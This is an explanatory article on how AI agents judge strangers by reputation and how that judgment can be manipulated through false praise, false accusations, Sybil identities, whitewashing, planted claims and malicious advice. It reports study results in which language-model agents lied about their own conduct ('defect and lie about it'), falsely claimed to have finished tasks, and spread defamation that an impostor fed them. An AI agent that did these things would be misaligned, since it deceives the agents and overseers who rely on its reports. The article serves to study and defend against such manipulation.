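# Manipulation of reputation signals among AI agents through false gossip and fake identities

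## How agents judge a stranger by reports from others

An AI agent is a program, today usually one that runs on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. Agents have begun to buy services from one another and delegate work to each other, often without having dealt with the other agent before. An agent usually judges such a stranger by its reputation, which it learns by looking up what others have reported about the stranger's past conduct. Anyone who profits from those reports has a reason to falsify them, by lying about someone, using invented identities or escaping a bad record. Online auction sites and shops have fought such tricks among people for decades. With AI agents, the central question is whether honest agents still benefit from being honest when others can fake the reports about them.

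Suppose an importer's purchasing agent needs a customs file translated tonight and finds two services, Alder and Birch, that it has never used. Alder has an average rating of 4.9 from 40 customers, and Birch has 4.6 from 300. On a message board that agents share, another buyer writes that Birch returned a file with three figures missing. In its listing, Alder promises to check every figure twice and says that two marketplaces have suspended Birch. The purchasing agent can't verify any of this before it pays. Alder is the better choice if it is all true, but probably the worse one if Alder's owner wrote all of it.

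### Why first-hand evidence runs out

An agent's safest evidence about a counterpart is what it has observed in its own dealings with that counterpart. Two agents that expect to meet many times need little other evidence, since each can keep helping for as long as the other helps back. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity. It depends on repeat meetings, which are rare in open markets.

Some of the best figures come from x402, a protocol through which software pays for online services in small amounts of digital currency. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026, in which 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent. In the 90 days studied most closely, 51.1% of buyer–provider pairs had exactly one payment. The 813 buyers whose next choice was predicted in the study had a median of 370 candidate providers.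 Buyers and providers are counted by payment address, which several agents may share, so the figures for single agents are uncertain. Still, an agent in this market mostly faces providers it has used once or never.

An agent could try all 370 providers for about $3.70, at a cent each, and that may be the right approach for trivial purchases. But a trial order only shows how a provider treats trial orders. Paying an independent evaluator is also impractical, at least for small jobs, because Ramji and colleagues give $1.00 as an example of a minimum fee, which is a hundred times the median payment.

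Biologists and social scientists met the same problem when they tried to explain cooperation in large human groups. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* attributes the failure of direct reciprocity to limited memory, misread behaviour and a natural limit on the number of partners. Software agents have less trouble with memory, but they still meet the same partners too rarely. Indirect reciprocity then takes over, with third parties helping those who are known to have helped others. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reduces it to two steps: A sees B help C, and then A helps B. In a large population, A seldom sees how B behaves and has to rely on reports from others.

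### The donation game

The standard model of indirect reciprocity is the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount c to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. Each donation produces a net gain of b − c, so agents are better off if they all donate than if they all refuse, but in any single round the donor does best by refusing. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated version in which agents alternate between the two roles and no pair meets twice, so no recipient can repay its donor.

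Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, showed how players who help can be repaid by others in the population. Every player has a public image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A player with strategy k helps only recipients whose score is at least k. With k = 0, a player helps newcomers and anyone else whose score is not negative. Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of 100 players with random initial values of k. Each act of help added b = 1 to the recipient's payoff and took c = 0.1 from the helper's, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, only k = 0 was left. Cooperation was less stable when they allowed mutation. Players who helped everybody spread by chance, players who refused to help then exploited them, and cooperation rose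 and fell in cycles.

When does a purely self-interested agent keep helping? Zhu and colleagues give the condition. Write γ for the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on a payoff one round later. Suppose that everyone sees every choice, and that one refusal ends all help from then on. A donor that helps now, and goes on helping whenever its turn comes, pays c today, receives b next round, pays c again, and so on:

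−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses gets zero now and in every later round, so helping is at least as good as refusing exactly when γ ≥ c/b. An agent that helps now receives help in the next round, which makes helping worthwhile if the agent cares enough about that round. If helping takes c = 1 from the donor and gives the recipient b = 3, an agent with γ = 0.9 earns about 8.9 by helping, while an agent with γ = 0.2 loses about 0.4 and would rather refuse.

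The condition depends heavily on everyone seeing every choice. If only the two partners see what the donor does, refusal has no consequences and self-interested agents all refuse. They also all refuse if the game has a known last round, because nobody helps in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the one before, and so on back to the start. Nowak and Sigmund tested intermediate levels of visibility by letting about ten random onlookers see each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Nowak and Sigmund also derived a second condition, which is necessary but not sufficient, that the probability q of knowing a partner's score must exceed c/b. It resembles the first condition but concerns knowledge instead of patience.

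Reports are an obvious way to raise q, since ten onlookers can tell the other ninety agents what they saw. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation remains possible at the same threshold, γ ≥ c/b, when the population learns of each choice only through the recipient's public message, provided that recipients tell the truth. But a recipient's own payoff does not depend on what it reports, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and a small bribe or a stake in a rival's sales would be enough to make it lie. Universal refusal also remains a stable outcome with gossip, for instance if all recipients send untruthful messages, although most of the language-model agents in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues cooperated once they could gossip.

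False reports weaken the incentive to help. Suppose the next donor looks only at the latest report about an agent. Let e be the probability that a helper gets a false bad report, and d the probability that a refuser gets a false good one. Helping then raises an agent's chance of receiving b next round from d to 1 − e, so it is worthwhile only if γb(1 − e − d) ≥ c, where γ is the discount factor. With c = 1, b = 3 and both error rates at 1/4, the minimum discount factor is 2/3, double the 1/3 needed when reports are accurate. With the same b and c, once e + d reaches 2/3, no discount factor below 1 makes helping worthwhile. False good reports about refusers weaken the incentive as much as false bad reports about helpers, because an agent gains from helping only through the difference in how later donors treat helpers and refusers.

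### Scores, gossip and listings

The purchasing agent in the opening case has three sorts of text in front of it, and each fails in its own way.

Ratings are the most familiar kind of report. A reputation system collects reports and turns them into a score or record that others can consult. eBay's system adds up positive and negative ratings, while other sites show an average. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an early attempt to build a reputation system for agents, Project NANDA at MIT. It is a registry that attaches signals such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts to agents from many operators. Reid and colleagues point out that these signals come from agents' reports about one another, so agents can also inflate or poison them, and no operator is responsible for the result.

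A score is compact and any program can compare two of them, but a single number leaves out a lot of information. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it. Alder has the higher level and Birch the greater maturity, but a buyer that sorts by average rating will miss Birch's advantage. A score also omits the reasons for an act. Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point just as a selfish player does, as Nowak and Sigmund note. The damage from one false accusation can therefore spread, because players who believe it and refuse to help the victim lose points themselves.

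Gossip is a report about an absent agent in ordinary language, so it can include the reasons for the agent's behavior. A score of plus or minus one can't convey that an agent "refused, but only because the other side had cheated twice." In Zhu and colleagues' setup, the recipient chooses one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a short public message that every later partner can read. Because gossip can contain this kind of detail, no fixed formula turns it into a decision. The reader has to judge how serious the complaint is, whether the speaker was in a position to know, and whether two messages describe the same incident.

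Buyers also see what sellers write about themselves. In open markets, as Ramji and colleagues note, anyone can list a service with "arbitrary descriptions". A buyer can't ignore listings, because a listing may be the only source on what a service does, what it costs and which files it accepts. But the same few lines can also contain a boast about quality or a remark about a competitor, and the format doesn't separate the seller's specifications from the seller's opinions.

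### Ways of faking a reputation

The methods of manipulation are few, and most predate AI agents. The examples continue the case of Alder and Birch, with Alder as the culprit or the beneficiary.

| Method | What the manipulator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False praise ("ballot stuffing" in the security literature) | Posts untrue good reports to raise an agent's reputation. | A business partner gives Alder five stars for a job it never ordered. |
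| False accusation ("bad-mouthing") | Posts untrue bad reports to lower an honest agent's reputation. | A buyer claims that Birch lost a file which Birch in fact delivered. |
| Sybil identities | Acts through several identities that look independent but have one controller. | Alder's owner opens 30 buyer accounts and rates Alder from each. |
| Whitewashing | Drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. | After a run of complaints Alder closes, and reopens the next day as Aspen. |
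| Building a good record in order to cheat later | Serves customers well until the reputation attracts a job worth stealing. | Alder completes 200 one-cent jobs, then keeps a $500 prepayment and delivers nothing. |
| Planted claims about a rival | Puts a damaging statement about a competitor into text that buyers' agents will read. | Alder's listing mentions that two marketplaces have suspended Birch. |

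In practice, manipulators combine false gossip with fake identities. Reid and colleagues work through a case in which one agent registers identities A, B, C and D. The first three report good dealings with D, and perhaps with one another, until each has a clean history. A stranger that looks up D finds several endorsements that appear independent, and they outnumber any complaint from a real customer. This works because the system counts each endorsing identity as a separate witness. Researchers have proved limits on what scoring rules can do about this, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) documents the practice in live registries under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for public records of agents and of feedback about them.

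Two rows of the table involve no false reports, so even perfect detection of lies would catch neither. An agent that builds a record and then cheats has earned all its good ratings, and a whitewasher leaves true bad ratings behind on a name it no longer uses. Gatta and colleagues analyse both as one decision. They treat reputation as capital, with a better and longer record bringing in more business and therefore more money that the agent could take by cheating. At each point the agent compares the income it can expect from keeping its name with the one-time gain from cheating, minus what it would lose by starting again from a worse position. If a new identity is easy to get and a credible record is quick to rebuild, cheating can be more profitable, even for an agent with an excellent reputation.

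A planted claim about a rival resembles a false accusation, but it appears in a product description rather than coming from a customer. A buyer's agent comes across it while looking for something else. The claim need not pass through any rating system, so a site that screens reviews for fraud may never check it.

### When the reader is a language model

Most of the classical work on these attacks assumes that a formula adds or averages the ratings, so an analyst can calculate how much 30 fake ones will change the result. A language model takes in prose as well as numbers. It may receive Alder's rating, the complaint about Birch and Alder's listing as one stretch of text, with no published rule for how much weight each part gets. The wording of a claim can then matter as much as its source, and a seller who can't change the ratings can still influence the model with a persuasive paragraph.

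A model that reads written reviews can also pick up clues that a program averaging star ratings can't detect. For example, it can notice that a complaint names a date and an order, that 30 reviews share an odd phrase, or that a report contradicts what it has seen in its own dealings. How well models use these clues in practice has to be tested by experiment.

Faking reports has also become cheaper. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, observes that generative models have made plausible text "nearly free" in networks where identities are also cheap. Reid and colleagues compare this with online shopping, where fake reviews have come from outsourced workers who had to be paid. One program can now write the reviews and run the accounts that post them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5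 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Running many agents is not fraud in itself, but it makes the number of accounts on such a network a poor measure of the number of independent opinions.

Easily created identities also weaken the penalties that back up reputation elsewhere. As Gatta and colleagues point out, a conventional seller who cheats may face a lawsuit or lose a business account, whereas the controller of an agent with no verified owner may lose only the agent's name. Some of the signs people use to tell sincere reviews from fake ones, such as specific detail and a variety of voices, were informative partly because they took effort to produce. A language model that learned from human writing to rely on those signs may continue to do so even when they no longer take much effort to produce.

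## False praise and false accusations between AI agents

In theory, cooperation that depends on reports can survive considerable lying. When donors in the donation game look only at the latest report, helping is worthwhile if γb(1 − e − d) ≥ c, where e is the rate of false bad reports about helpers and d is the rate of false good reports about refusers. For patient agents with γ = 0.99, b = 3 and c = 1, this holds when e + d is below about 0.66. Helping would therefore still be worthwhile if liars falsified 30% of the reports about helpers and 30% of those about refusers. These numbers illustrate the formula, not an actual market.

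An agent also cares how much its honesty earns, which depends on how long a false report does damage. Suppose that 5% of the reports about helpers are false and that all reports about refusers are true. Without any false reports, an agent that always helps would have a total discounted payoff of 99.0. If donors look only at the latest report, the false accusations lower this to 91.5, since each one costs the agent a single round of help before a newer report replaces it. But the strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proofs never forgives. One message that an agent refused ends all help to that agent for good, and its payoff becomes

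(γb(1 − e) − c) / (1 − γ²(1 − e)) = 26.4

Helping still earns more than refusing, which earns nothing, but the reward for honesty falls by nearly three quarters. The forgiving rule has the opposite weakness, because one false good report fully restores a cheat's reputation.

Both calculations assume that the lies are spread evenly over all agents, but a liar with a particular rival has no reason to spread them evenly. Suppose that liars in a market of 100 agents falsify 70% of the reports about Birch, the translation service in the opening example, and none about the others. The average e is then 0.7%, far below the limit, but Birch's own e is 70%. Each act of help costs Birch 1 and now returns only 0.99 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.89, so Birch does better by refusing. If it refuses, the bad reports about it become true, and anyone who investigates later will confirm them.

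Concentrated false praise works similarly. If we ignore the small discount, an honest helper gives 1 and gets 3 over two rounds, for a net gain of 2. A refuser whose accomplices always report that it helped gets 3 and gives nothing, so it earns more than the honest agents even if nearly every other report in the market is accurate.

### Gossip among language-model agents

Language models don't apply a fixed rule to the reports they read. Zhu and colleagues built a framework called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) to study how they respond. In each encounter, one agent, the actor, decides whether to help. Another, the witness, sees the decision and posts a public message about it in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. All the other agents are the audience and know only what the witness wrote. In the donation game, the actor is the donor and the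 witness is the recipient.

Each agent uses a language model to choose its actions and write its gossip. The model's input includes the agent's history and the full public log of messages. The agent also writes short reflections that go into its memory. The prompts describe the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They include an explanation of how game theorists check whether a strategy is stable, but no instruction to cooperate or to protect the agent's reputation.

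The main experiment had nine agents and 36 rounds, just enough for every pair to meet once, so each agent made only four decisions as a donor. Helping reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and told the agents in their prompts that the game would continue indefinitely. They ran eight models with five random seeds each. The last two columns of the table come from a variant in which donors also publish reports about themselves.

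| Model | Donors who helped, no gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip and self-reports | Self-reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
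| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model. The size of the effect is uncertain for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen, whose results with gossip have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

To test whether the agents helped because they benefit from a good reputation, Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, below the threshold of c/b = 0.2, so that helping became a losing choice. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner then stopped helping and o4-mini helped in 1% of cases, as the theory predicts for self-interested agents. GPT-4o mini still helped every time. A group of agents like GPT-4o mini will look very cooperative, but a cheat can exploit them because a bad reputation does it little harm.

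Zhu and colleagues also tested gossip in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller chooses between high quality, which costs 1 to produce, and low quality, which costs nothing. A buyer can pay 3 for a customised product, pay 1 for a standard one, or refuse to buy, and then posts a review. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. Sellers' average payoff rose from 1.06 to 1.91, so honest sellers earned more.

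That didn't happen with every model. Reviews raised the buyers' average payoff for all eight models, but raised the sellers' payoff for only four and lowered it for the other four. The clearest case is Kimi, whose sellers went from 26% to 99% high quality, but whose buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time. The sellers' payoff fell from 1.05 to 0.76. That drop is small compared with the variation between runs, but there is no sign that these sellers gained from better quality. Honest sellers can evidently lose out even in a market without liars, if buyers read good reviews and still won't pay for quality.

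In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Without an agreed meaning for the digits, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. When the prompts explained that 1 was good and 0 was bad, o4-mini's cooperation rose to 99%. Qwen's reached only 36%, compared with 69% with written gossip. Some models therefore cooperate more when they can read why a witness approves or disapproves. These runs had no planted liars, so they don't show whether written gossip is harder to fake than a rating.

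### Two colluders

Zhu and colleagues first added an agent that always refused to help and never posted. The other agents helped it less as it met more of them, and those running on reasoning models criticised it in 92.2% of encounters. Because this agent posted no false gossip, the result shows only that true gossip can isolate an agent that refuses to help.

In the second test, two colluding agents always refused to help, gave each other false praise and falsely accused the honest agents of misconduct. With most but not all of the eight models, the honest agents ended with a higher average payoff than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues report that capable models checked public reports against each other, discounted the false accusations and gave the colluders less help.

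No two agents meet twice in the donation game, so an agent that a colluder has cheated can't use that experience in a later encounter with the colluder, but it can use it to judge what the colluder writes. An agent knows how it has behaved, so if a colluder falsely accuses it, it knows the colluder lies and can distrust the colluder's other messages. If a colluder has refused to help it, it can also catch the accomplice, because it knows the accomplice's praise for that colluder is false.

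In a group of nine, each agent soon gets such evidence, because it meets everyone else and the colluders slander everyone. But the purchasing agent in the opening example has never dealt with Alder, Birch or the buyer who complained about Birch, so it can't compare any of the reports with its own experience. Most buyers in large markets are more like the purchasing agent than like Zhu and colleagues' agents.

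A rough calculation shows that two colluders are also a fairly weak attack. Suppose that two of nine agents collude and that the others believe the latest report without checking it. An honest agent that helps will get help in the next round if its recipient was honest (a 6/8 chance) and its next donor is honest too (then a 5/7 chance). With the payoffs in the experiment, helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and returns 0.99 × 5 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 2.65. The return would still be 1.06 with four colluders and would fall below 1 only with five, to 0.53.

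This leaves out the further damage when agents refuse to help a slandered agent and lose their own good reputations as a result. Still, two liars among nine don't remove the incentive to help, even if the readers believe every lie. A test with four or five colluders would reveal more about how well models detect lies.

The colluders were also easy to catch because they refused to help anyone they met. A cleverer liar would help all its partners and lie about one competitor. Most agents that had dealt with it would then have found it reliable, so first-hand evidence would count in its favour. The payoff comparison shows only that honest agents did better than the attackers. The honest agents may have done much worse than they would have without any attackers.

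Even agents that recognise a liar don't always stop cooperating with it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone loses out. Some players announced that they would cooperate and then didn't. In 720 trials with six model families, the other agents quickly detected the deception, but a substantial fraction of them kept cooperating.

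It is also unclear whether better reasoning protects a model. The strongest reasoners did well in ALIGN, but *Lying with Truths* (Hu et al., 2026) found that reasoning models were more susceptible to colluding agents than ordinary models. A likely explanation is that *Lying with Truths* used rumours about real events, which a model can't check against its own dealings.

### Rating the gossiper

An agent with no first-hand evidence about the subject of a report can still consider whether the speaker is trustworthy. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built this check into RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents. Each agent keeps a written opinion of the others, with a score from −1 to 1, and uses it to decide whom to stay connected with. After an encounter, an agent may tell a third agent about its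 partner. The listener rates the gossip on a five-point scale from very uncredible to very credible, based on the speaker's reputation and on how much earlier gossip the listener has found unreliable.

Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, half described as self-interested and half as altruistic. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, agents cooperated 93% of the time with RepuNet and 9% without it. Gossip contributed little to this increase. Agents that formed opinions only from their own encounters still cooperated 90% of the time, while agents that gossiped but kept no reputations cooperated 46% of the time. Removing gossip made a difference of only four and two percentage points in the other two scenarios, an energy-saving programme and an investment game.

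The small effect of gossip is good for honest agents in settings like this one, where partners can meet again and choose whom to keep. An agent that can rely on its own experience is less vulnerable to false reports. We can infer little from this result about markets of strangers, where reports are often the only evidence.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with people's preference for negative gossip. The agents that others talked about most also had the best reputations. If gossip is mostly positive elsewhere too, false praise would blend in easily, while a false accusation would be unusual enough to attract attention. RepuNet's rules also make accusations more powerful in one respect, because a listener can cut its connection to an agent over gossip but can't form a connection with an agent it has never met, even if others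 praise it.

None of Ren and colleagues' experiments included a lying gossiper, so the credibility ratings remain untested against the problem they are meant to solve. The ratings are also open to manipulation, because the listener trusts speakers with good reputations, and those reputations depend partly on gossip. Two colluders that praise each other can therefore make each other's accusations more believable. Those accusations also lower the victim's reputation, which makes its denials less credible. Frequent lies can also protect cheats from true complaints, because a listener that has heard a lot of unreliable gossip will trust all gossip less.

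*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) studies a simpler way of combining opinions. The agents are programs that learn by trial and error, not language models, and each holds an opinion between −1 and 1 about every other agent. An agent updates its opinion when it sees another agent behave well or badly, then replaces it with the average opinion of all agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius. Agents rely on their own observations when the radius is zero and all share the same opinions when it is infinite. Wu and Silva found that the radius affected cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in Harvest, a game in which agents that pick too many apples prevent new ones from growing. In Harvest, spreading reputations led to more sustainable picking and less conflict.

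The agents in Wu and Silva's model never lie about their opinions, although they note that gossip can still lead a group to agree on a mistaken one. We can use the model's averaging rule to calculate the effect one liar could have. Suppose everyone rightly gives an agent a score of 1 and the liar announces −1. In a neighbourhood of five that includes the liar, the average drops to 0.6. In a population of 100 with an infinite radius, it drops only to 0.98, but this changes the score everyone gives the agent.

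A wider radius therefore dilutes a single lie but also spreads it further. The dilution protects agents well against a lone liar, provided that fake identities don't inflate the number of voices. If one owner controls 60 of the 100 agents, the average becomes −0.2, and no honest agent is close enough to the victim to escape it.

### Lies without instructions

The colluders in ALIGN lied because the researchers instructed them to, but some models in the same experiments also wrote false reports without being told to. In one round with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an agent called Jack refused to help Luke, and Luke publicly thanked him for cooperating. In a round with Qwen, Jack helped Kate, but she announced that he had defected, condemned him, and advised other agents to withhold cooperation until he improved.

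Neither Luke nor Kate had anything obvious to gain, so their false claims may have been mistakes. Kate's message even stressed the importance of reliable feedback. Jack's reputation suffers either way, but the difference matters for defences, because a rule that punishes agents for self-serving lies won't prevent errors that bring the speaker no benefit.

False accusations of this kind were probably rare. Chat models used a praising tone for 97.6% of helpful acts and reasoning models for 99.4%, so even if all the remaining messages were false accusations, e would be under 3%. With b = 5 and γ = 0.99, helping is worthwhile until e + d reaches about 0.80. The main experiment therefore barely tested how well honest agents withstand false accusations, although Zhu and colleagues cite its high cooperation as evidence that ALIGN withstands untruthful gossip.

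Models lied far more often about themselves than about others. In the variant with self-reports, the donor publishes an account of its own action, and the recipient still posts its message. Qwen's agents never helped, but 64% of their reports claimed that they had. Llama 4 Maverick's agents helped in 15% of cases and reported truthfully in 15%, so they seem to have presented almost every refusal as help.

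One of Qwen's agents reasoned in the first round that the recipient would expose its lie, but that later agents would be unsure whom to believe because neither side had a track record. It concluded that it should "defect and lie about it". This plan was bad for the group, as Qwen's average discounted payoff fell from 10.71 with ordinary gossip to zero with self-reports. Llama's fell from 14.45 to 2.21 and Kimi's from 11.21 to 3.29.

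Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models when donors can lie about themselves, which is true of five of the eight. With the other three, witnesses still filed reports, but the chance to dispute them was enough to ruin cooperation that had worked before. Donors could contradict a report much as a seller can reply to a bad review.

Rounds in which the donor had helped and had nothing to hide also inflate the better models' honesty rates, so those rates don't show a buyer how often an agent admits to bad conduct. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat reported truthfully 88% of the time, but it refused to help in 27% of cases and made false reports in 12%. If all the false reports were about refusals, it covered up about 44% of its refusals. Under the same assumption, o4-mini covered up about half of its few refusals.

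False self-reports have also appeared outside games. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. The agents may have believed their own reports, but a record built from such reports would still make them look more reliable than they were.

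### Honest agents that spread lies

A false report can also start with a person and spread through an agent that does not intend to deceive anyone. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an impostor got an agent to spread defamatory claims about a person within the agents' community. The impostor did not need a colluding agent or a good reputation, because the agent passed on the claims in its own name. The kind of cross-checking that worked in ALIGN would be little use here, because other agents might have had only good experiences with the sender and none with the person it described.

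If an agent saves a false claim to memory, the claim can influence its decisions long after the conversation in which it heard it. The agents in the study ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an agent save notes and edit its own instructions, and loads some of those files into the model's input on every turn. An agent that saves a false claim this way may act more like the unforgiving rule, under which a 5% rate of false accusations destroyed most of the reward for honesty, than like the rule that looks only at the latest report.

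Gossip also helped the agents defend themselves. In another case, someone tried to access the agents' configuration files, and the attempt failed after the agents warned each other about the suspicious requests. Each case happened only once, in a study designed to find failures, so they don't show how often gossip among agents does harm or good. They do show why gossip is difficult to limit: a warning about a stranger is also an accusation, and an agent that acts quickly enough to stop an attack has little time to check whether the warning is true.

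## How language models weigh reports they cannot check

An agent with no time to check a warning must still decide how much weight to give it. People face the same problem when a stranger tells them something. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues used the term "epistemic vigilance" for the way people protect themselves from being misinformed. As Basta, Haghighi and colleagues explain in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a vigilant listener judges whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning and whether the content fits with what the listener already knows. Vigilance differs from distrust because a vigilant listener accepts claims that withstand scrutiny.

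A buyer complained that Birch returned a file with three figures missing. The buyer would know this if it really ordered the file, but it has a motive to lie if Alder paid it. The complaint is a little surprising given Birch's average rating of 4.6 from 300 customers, but one bad job wouldn't contradict that average. The purchasing agent can't determine much more, because a stranger can easily claim to be a customer.

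When several reports agree, a careful listener asks how many independent sources they come from, since there may be far fewer sources than reports.

### Five witnesses and five copies

Suppose the purchasing agent initially puts the chance that Birch is careless at 10%. It expects 60% of customers to complain about a careless service and 20% about a careful one. It then finds five reports about Birch, all complaints.

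A complaint is three times as likely if Birch is careless, so by Bayes' rule each independent complaint triples the odds of carelessness. The odds start at 1 to 9. Five complaints from five separate customers raise them to 3⁵ to 9, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. If one customer complained and four other accounts copied the text, the odds triple only once, and the probability is 25%.

| Where the five complaints came from | Probability that Birch is careless |
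|---|---|
| Five separate customers | 96% |
| One customer, copied by four accounts | 25% |
| A rival that would complain whatever Birch did | 10% |
| Probably separate customers, but with a 1% chance of copying | 80% |
| Probably separate customers, but with a 10% chance of copying | 42% |

Even a slight suspicion of copying matters a great deal, because perfect agreement is a sign of copying. Five separate customers of a careless service would all complain only 8% of the time, while copies always agree. A listener that ignores the possibility of copying makes a larger error with each copy. In simulations for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a listener that treated all reports as independent became steadily more overconfident as reports based on the same evidence accumulated.

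### Convincing detail

A language model doesn't apply Bayes' rule unless someone builds it in, so researchers have to run experiments to learn how it weighs evidence. Most of these experiments concern facts about the world, not the conduct of other agents.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran over a million trials with six models. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. Pradhan and Goley varied how one source supported its number. In some trials it described a plausible method with valid statistics, and in others it described the same method with impossible statistics. For example, one message gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, when a correct interval for the study's sample of 2,400 customers would run from about 73% to 77%.

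When the models reviewed this kind of message on its own, they identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of cases. They were less reliable with other errors, and no model spotted an impossible p-value in a marketing report more than 23% of the time. They also criticised every valid message, so a buyer cannot judge whether a claim is valid from a model's objection alone.

In the group chat, the same models hardly distinguished impossible statistics from valid ones. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources and 1 means it matched the source's own figure. When no other source agreed with it, the source's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.48 and 0.58. Across all six models, impossible statistics added about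 74% as much influence as valid ones.

Some models recognized that a source was suspicious but still relied on it. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a source's interval of 48.97% to 49.03% was suspicious and that "something seems off". It then estimated 52–55%, much closer to that source's 49% than to the 82% that the other sources supported.

Asking the models to think critically made no real difference. A checklist that named the exact errors to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.39, but also reduced the influence of valid statistics by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produce general scepticism instead of better judgement. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-5.4, where the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and that of valid statistics by only 0.04. But the checklist increased the influence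 of impossible statistics on two of the other models, and a buyer seldom knows in advance which error a liar will make.

None of these trials involved an accusation against another agent, and gossip rarely includes confidence intervals. The result is still relevant because the purchasing agent also reads several conflicting reports at once, the situation in which the models stopped using their ability to spot errors. A false complaint with an order number and an error rate may persuade a model even if the numbers are inconsistent. However, jargon from the wrong field gave a source almost no extra influence.

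### Advice from strangers

The speaker's motives matter especially when a report recommends an action. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents on 24 tasks of three kinds: finding a safe download among real websites, picking the best deal from online listings that included a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. At every step, an adviser running on GPT-5 sent the agent a suggestion. The adviser had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

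Without advice, each model solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised the average by 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Malicious advice lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's score the least, by 28 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's the most, by 48. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code. There were only four website tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough, but every model did worse with a malicious adviser.

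In the shopping tasks, as in the purchasing agent's problem, a stranger recommends a seller. Malicious advice lowered the models' performance by 46 points on these tasks, even though they could read all the listings. Gossip may be even harder to resist, because it often concerns past conduct that the listener can't inspect.

The models could tell good advice from bad when Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave helpful suggestions an average of 0.54 and malicious ones −0.47. Robinson and colleagues infer that the models understood the advice but trusted the adviser too readily. Warning the model that the advice might be manipulative improved results with a malicious adviser by 18 points. Having it choose an action and rate the advised one in separate contexts, without the adviser's message in either, improved them by 36 points. But these fixes lowered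 performance with a helpful adviser by 16 and 17 points respectively.

So a model that resists more manipulation hasn't necessarily become a better judge. Basta and colleagues measure the difference with a method from signal detection theory. They let a simulated user dispute a model's answers to factual questions, both when the model was wrong and when it was right. Let H be the share of valid corrections that the model accepts and F the share of false ones. The model's ability to discriminate is then

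d′ = z(H) − z(F)

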